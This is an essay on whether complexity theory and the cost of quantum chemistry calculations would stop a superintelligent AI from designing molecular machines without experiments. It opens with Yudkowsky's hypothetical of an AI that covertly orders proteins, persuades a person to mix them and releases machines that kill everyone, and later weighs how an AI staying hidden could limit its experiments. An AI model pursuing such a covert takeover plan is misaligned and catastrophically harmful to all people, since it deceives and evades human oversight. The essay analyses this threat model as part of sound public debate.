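Some warnings about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, rest on the assumption that it could design new machines by calculation alone. In a well-known example from 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, described a hypothetical AI system that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the results in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds diamond-like microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment.

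The plan depends on getting the designs right with almost no experiments. Experiments can fail, someone may notice them, and if the AI system needed years of laboratory work, people would have time to stop it. Writers who disagree about the plan have therefore argued over how much of quantum chemistry any intelligence could calculate.

### Arguments that hardness limits any intelligence

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) investigated whether Yudkowsky's machines are a realistic threat in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. In a separate essay, titotal tested what computers can predict by asking how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1%. The band gap is the range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs.

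The fastest common method is the local density approximation (LDA), a simple functional that often gives only half the true band gap or less. The GW method describes the interactions between electrons in more detail and is much more accurate. Its computing time grows as N⁴ for N outer electrons, compared with N³ for LDA. The table gives titotal's rough estimates for a 128-core computer.

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
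|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the full GW method got the band gap wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No current method can guarantee 1% accuracy for every material, and titotal sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would find one that can. He estimates a greater than 99% chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan is beyond practical computation, meaning that the AI system could not carry it out in the first few tries with almost no experiments.

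Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the venture capital firm Pebblebed, makes a more general argument. He points out that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove what an intelligent system cannot do, whereas computer scientists have defined hardness precisely. His examples are NP-complete problems, such as choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Because hardness results apply to every algorithm, he describes hard problems as boxes that no intelligence can escape. He says engineers could build such boxes deliberately, as cryptographers do, and he expects AI systems to run into natural ones as well. He uses this to argue against drastic restrictions on AI research. The essay does not discuss chemistry or QMA.

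The comparison with cryptography is limited because a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key, and NP-completeness does not guarantee that. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on a version of the knapsack problem, and Adi Shamir broke it a few years later. The general problem is NP-complete, but the cipher produced only instances with a hidden structure that made them easy to solve.

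Similar arguments continue to appear. *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a personal newsletter, argues that if P and NP differ, they differ for every possible reasoner, however clever its heuristics. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) more cautiously predicts that a superintelligence would be much better than people at finding structure, proving theorems and designing experiments, but still unable to answer every question.

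### Arguments that complexity theory sets no useful bound

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to the writer Ramez Naam. Naam had observed that computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard, because the work grows much faster than the size of the system being simulated. He took this as a sign that an AI could not improve itself explosively.

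Gwern lists ways around a hardness result, such as using a method that works well on typical instances, specialising in one kind of input, accepting an approximate answer, or changing the problem. For example, computers have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. An AI system could also use faster hardware and better code. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AI systems are omnipotent.

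Some of these comparisons transfer poorly to chemistry. An error of 0.0474% in the total energy of a water molecule is about 23 kcal/mol, or 23 times chemical accuracy, although part of it would cancel in an energy difference. Gwern also points out that computers play Go far better than people, even though perfect play is PSPACE-hard. But a Go program only has to beat its opponent, which it can do with imperfect moves. A predicted reaction rate has to be close to the real one, and it may not be close enough even if it is better than a chemist's estimate.

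*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI. It argues that hardness results mostly concern deterministic methods that solve every instance, so a probabilistic method, an approximation or a shortcut for a particular instance may still work.

For ground-state energies this is only partly right, because the hardness theorems already allow for randomness, quantum computers and small errors. If BQP and QMA differ, fast probabilistic and quantum methods fail too, unless they allow a larger error or handle only some systems. A designer can still exploit the structure of a particular molecule, or find a way to avoid the calculation. In the comments, the post's writer accepts that some ciphers may be unbreakable even for a superintelligence, but doubts that this would protect anyone, since attackers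 can usually bypass a cipher.

### Theorems, current methods and missing data

In the comments on titotal's post about nanobots, the head of a company trying to build molecular machines reported that simulations are far less precise than needed for mechanosynthesis, which means building a structure by pushing atoms into place. The commenter said that experiments rarely matched simulations that had taken days or weeks.

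The commenter also made claims that go too far. One was that an adequate method would take n⁷ steps and could treat nothing larger than helium, but chemists have applied local versions of such methods to chains of 120 carbon atoms. Another was that it is provably impossible to do better than methods with n³ or n⁴ steps. Asked for a proof, the commenter replied that density functional theory leaves out forces that matter, such as the weak van der Waals attraction between neighbouring molecules. That is a fault of particular functionals, which chemists now routinely correct, and it doesn't prove a limit on all possible methods.

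The commenter's argument about data is stronger. Developers could train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because laboratories had measured hundreds of thousands of protein structures. No such collection exists for mechanosynthesis. Many approximate models could fit the published results and still disagree about untried reactions, and a designer without a laboratory could not tell which model was right. The commenter compared the designer's problem to asking ten thousand scientists to think for a billion years about how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

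Other participants replied that a failure to find better methods in 80 years does not show that none exist. An AI system might notice regularities that people have missed, find conditions under which simple models work, or ask a laboratory for the few measurements it needs. The comparison with fingers is also imperfect, because the known equations of quantum mechanics determine how a reaction goes, whereas no calculation can reveal a hidden number of fingers. Accurate calculations could therefore supply the missing data, if the designer had the computing resources to do them.

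The exchange combines three kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Support | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| No fast method gives the right energy for every system | Hardness theorems, and the assumption that BQP and QMA differ | A proof that BQP equals QMA |
| A GW calculation on 10,000 electrons takes 19,000 years | The growth rate of one method | A better method or a faster computer |
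| No model is reliable for a new kind of reaction without measurements | The lack of reference data | Experiments, or affordable accurate calculations |

Most of titotal's essay on band gaps makes the second kind of claim. Both methods it discusses take polynomial time, so complexity theorists would call them efficient. Some versions of GW have computing times that grow as N³. If such a version took the same 100 minutes for 100 electrons, the essay's estimate of 19,000 years would fall to 190 years. The essay begins with an exponential, the roughly 10⁸⁴ numbers needed to tabulate the wavefunction of 28 electrons on a coarse grid. But, like a count of determinants, this figure does not show that the problem is hard.

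### What the theorems rule out for every designer

*Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* asks whether problems such as the Hubbard model remain unsolved because people lack ingenuity or because the problems are inherently difficult. For the general ground-state problem, the theorems imply that if BQP and QMA differ, every polynomial-time method gives wrong answers for some systems at the precision in the theorems. This includes methods that nobody has thought of yet and neural networks that take polynomial time to train and run. A superintelligence might find better algorithms than people have, but its polynomial-time algorithms would have the same limit.

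The theorems also limit what a designer can check. Someone who has found a low-energy state can measure its energy, which gives an upper bound on the ground-state energy. Showing that no lower state exists is harder. If there were always a short proof of this that a quantum computer could check, QMA would equal coQMA, the class of problems whose no-answers have such proofs, and specialists doubt that the two are equal. A designer would therefore often have to rely on methods that usually work but have no guarantee, which is a serious weakness in a plan that has to succeed the first time.

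The conclusion that a designer cannot model a particular catalyst or machine requires further assumptions about which systems the designer needs, how large they are, how accurate the answer must be, and whether the designer has to rely on calculation at all.

### From every system to the ones a designer needs

A proof that the general electronic structure problem is hard does not show for how many systems of electrons it is hard. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* makes a related point about proteins. Natural proteins are a tiny, highly structured subset of all possible sequences. They fall into a few thousand families of shapes and bear little resemblance to the instances in NP-hardness proofs.

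The hardness proofs for protein folding do not show that the structures of natural proteins are hard to predict. Natural proteins fold easily, but a newly invented one may not fold.

Gharibian and Le Gall, who introduced the version of the energy problem with a guiding state, discuss the same gap in *Dequantizing the Quantum Singular Value Transformation* (2021). They suggest that special properties of a Hamiltonian, such as its geometry, could make the problem easier than their worst-case theorem implies. They leave open whether the problem is hard on average.

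Nobody has proved average-case hardness for realistic molecules, so the hardness of some systems does not imply that a particular system is hard, though it may be.

### From growth rates to a given size

Complexity theorems describe how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, but a designer usually wants the answer for one system. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* points out that a single instance cannot be a computationally hard problem, because some fixed amount of computation will solve it. Once someone has calculated the energy of a molecule, for example, a one-line program can print it.

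The theorems do not show that a system of a given size is impossible to solve. Solving it takes a fixed amount of computation, but that amount may still be infeasible, as it is for listing the 10⁵⁸ determinants of 100 electrons in 100 orbitals.

How fast computation grows does determine how much extra hardware helps, which matters for Gwern's argument that a powerful AI system could simply use more of it. Suppose a designer has a million times as much computing power as today's chemists:

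| Growth of the method | Gain from a million times more computing power |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 20 more qubits |
| n⁷ | Systems 7 times as large |
| n³ | Systems 100 times as large |

If the best method for some catalyst scales exponentially, buying more computers barely helps and the designer needs a better algorithm, which AI systems may find. OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is a possible early example, but The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports the company's caution that practical improvements "will require significant further research".

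### From exact energies to useful ones

The QMA-hardness theorems cover chemical accuracy for the total energy of a large molecule. Whether a designer needs that accuracy depends on the product's use. An LED with a band gap of 2.4 electronvolts, for example, emits green light at about 517 nanometres. If the calculated gap is wrong by 1%, the wavelength differs by about 5 nanometres and the light is still green. If the true gap is 10% smaller than calculated, the light is yellow.

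A designer can also leave a margin for error, as engineers do when they are uncertain about the strength of steel. Suppose a coating fails when its atoms cross a single energy barrier, and the designer aims for a barrier of 35 kcal/mol. By the Eyring equation, the average time to failure at room temperature is then about 230,000 years. If the true barrier is 3 kcal/mol lower than calculated, the average is still more than 1,400 years.

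Other goals leave no room for a margin. Many drugs exist in two mirror-image forms, only one of which has the desired effect. For a catalyst to make 95% of the right form, the energy barriers to the two forms must differ by about 1.7 kcal/mol. Independent errors of 3 kcal/mol in each calculated barrier would often be enough to reverse the predicted preference. Much of the error usually cancels because the two reactions are similar, but the designer has to be sure that it does.

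The argument that a designer who cannot compute exact energies cannot make useful predictions therefore fails for products that tolerate errors, but partly holds for products that depend on small energy differences.

### From calculation to experiment

A designer who cannot calculate a property can measure it, and chemists already combine calculation with measurement. Chan describes chemical simulation as adding the next chapter to an ongoing story, because measurements, related compounds and approximate calculations already give partial answers to most open problems.

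Chan explains that in drug binding, for example, the changes in energy and entropy are often similar in size and opposite in effect, so the binding strength is a small difference between large quantities. Density functional theory is too slow for the huge number of energies needed, so chemists instead use faster models fitted to quantum calculations.

According to Quantum Frontiers, physical properties often change smoothly with a system's parameters, so an AI system can learn them from examples even when it cannot calculate them from scratch. The examples could come from experiments or from quantum computers, which may one day produce accurate data faster than laboratories.

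The drawbacks of relying on experiments are the strongest part of titotal's argument. Suppose a plan has five steps and each design has a 90% chance of working the first time. The chance that all five work on the first attempt is 59%. With three independent attempts at each step, it rises to 99.5%. A designer who can experiment freely hardly needs better calculations, but one who has to stay hidden, or act before anyone can respond, gets fewer attempts.

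The two sides disagree about how much the need for experiments matters. *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that even a superintelligence may need trial and error to develop nanotechnology, but suggests that the experiments could be quick or cheap. The head of the nanotechnology company expects years of work, because no laboratory has the right equipment and just preparing the chemicals and surfaces takes a long time. That estimate is based on direct experience, but only with the pace of human laboratories.

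### Choosing an easier system

A designer can choose to build something that is easy to model, whereas chemists who study an enzyme have to model the one they find. An engineer can build a bridge from beams whose strength is easy to calculate, without having to predict how a random pile of rocks would bear the load. Gwern makes a similar point with warehouse robots that follow markings on the floor because they cannot navigate as well as people.

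Molecular designers have the same freedom. The head of the nanotechnology company expects AI to help a great deal with machine parts that are large, rigid and slow enough not to break or form chemical bonds. Simple models that treat atoms as balls joined by springs are enough for such parts, so they don't need a quantum calculation. Designers can also choose molecules whose electrons are all paired, which the standard methods handle well.

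A theorem that some systems are intractable limits a designer only if the design has to use one of them, and this is the weakest part of the inference from QMA-hardness. Finding a tractable system with the required properties may still be difficult, and assembling a machine from easily modelled parts may require a chemical reaction that is hard to model. Mechanosynthesis is an example, since it breaks and forms bonds at every step.

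### When the goal requires a hard system

Some products may need strongly correlated electrons. The best-known candidates are superconductors that work at higher temperatures and catalysts that break strong bonds under mild conditions.

The usual example of a catalyst is nitrogenase, an enzyme that makes ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure. Chan doubts that copying it would save much energy. Efficient factories use about 26 gigajoules per ton of ammonia, while the enzyme uses about 24 in fuel, not counting the energy bacteria use to make the enzyme. The enzyme is also extremely slow. A designer who only wants cheap ammonia therefore has no obvious need to model it, although understanding it might help with other catalysts.

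Understanding nitrogenase also requires different calculations from the one in the theorems. Besides the energy differences between steps, chemists need to know where protons attach, in a model of a few hundred atoms that includes the FeMo-cofactor's surroundings. According to Chan, the only practical method for this is density functional theory, which can be badly wrong for transition metals. Chemists look for results that are consistent across several functionals and check them against experiments.

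High-temperature superconductors are a harder case. Some copper oxides superconduct above 130 kelvin, where k_BT is about 0.26 kcal/mol. The competing states are so close in energy that a designer has less room for error than with most molecules. However, the known candidate states are simple enough for a classical computer to represent.

People have found catalysts and superconductors without accurate calculations. Alwin Mittasch's group at the German company BASF tested about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 experiments to find a good catalyst for making ammonia. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in copper oxides in 1986 by making and measuring oxides, and physicists still disagree about how it works. A superintelligent designer could presumably search more efficiently, but it too would have to make samples if it could not calculate the answer.

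A useful material has to reach its working state through some physical process, and a quantum computer could probably simulate that process in polynomial time. QMA-hardness would therefore probably not stop a designer with a large enough quantum computer from predicting materials that people can actually make. The simulation could still take too long in practice, since covering a millisecond in femtosecond steps takes 10¹² steps.

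A designer with only classical computers could face a different barrier. Quantum Frontiers lists the conditions a natural phenomenon would have to meet to be beyond any classical AI system, even one trained on data. The physical system must come in any size and have many independent parameters. A quantum computer must be able to calculate the property of interest efficiently, and an experiment or a quantum computer must be able to confirm the result. The property must also be hard to calculate classically for typical parameter values, not just for a few specially constructed ones.

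Google has reported a signal of this kind in random quantum circuits, but nobody has yet shown that a useful material has one. If some superconductors do, a designer without a quantum computer would have to find them by making and measuring candidate materials.
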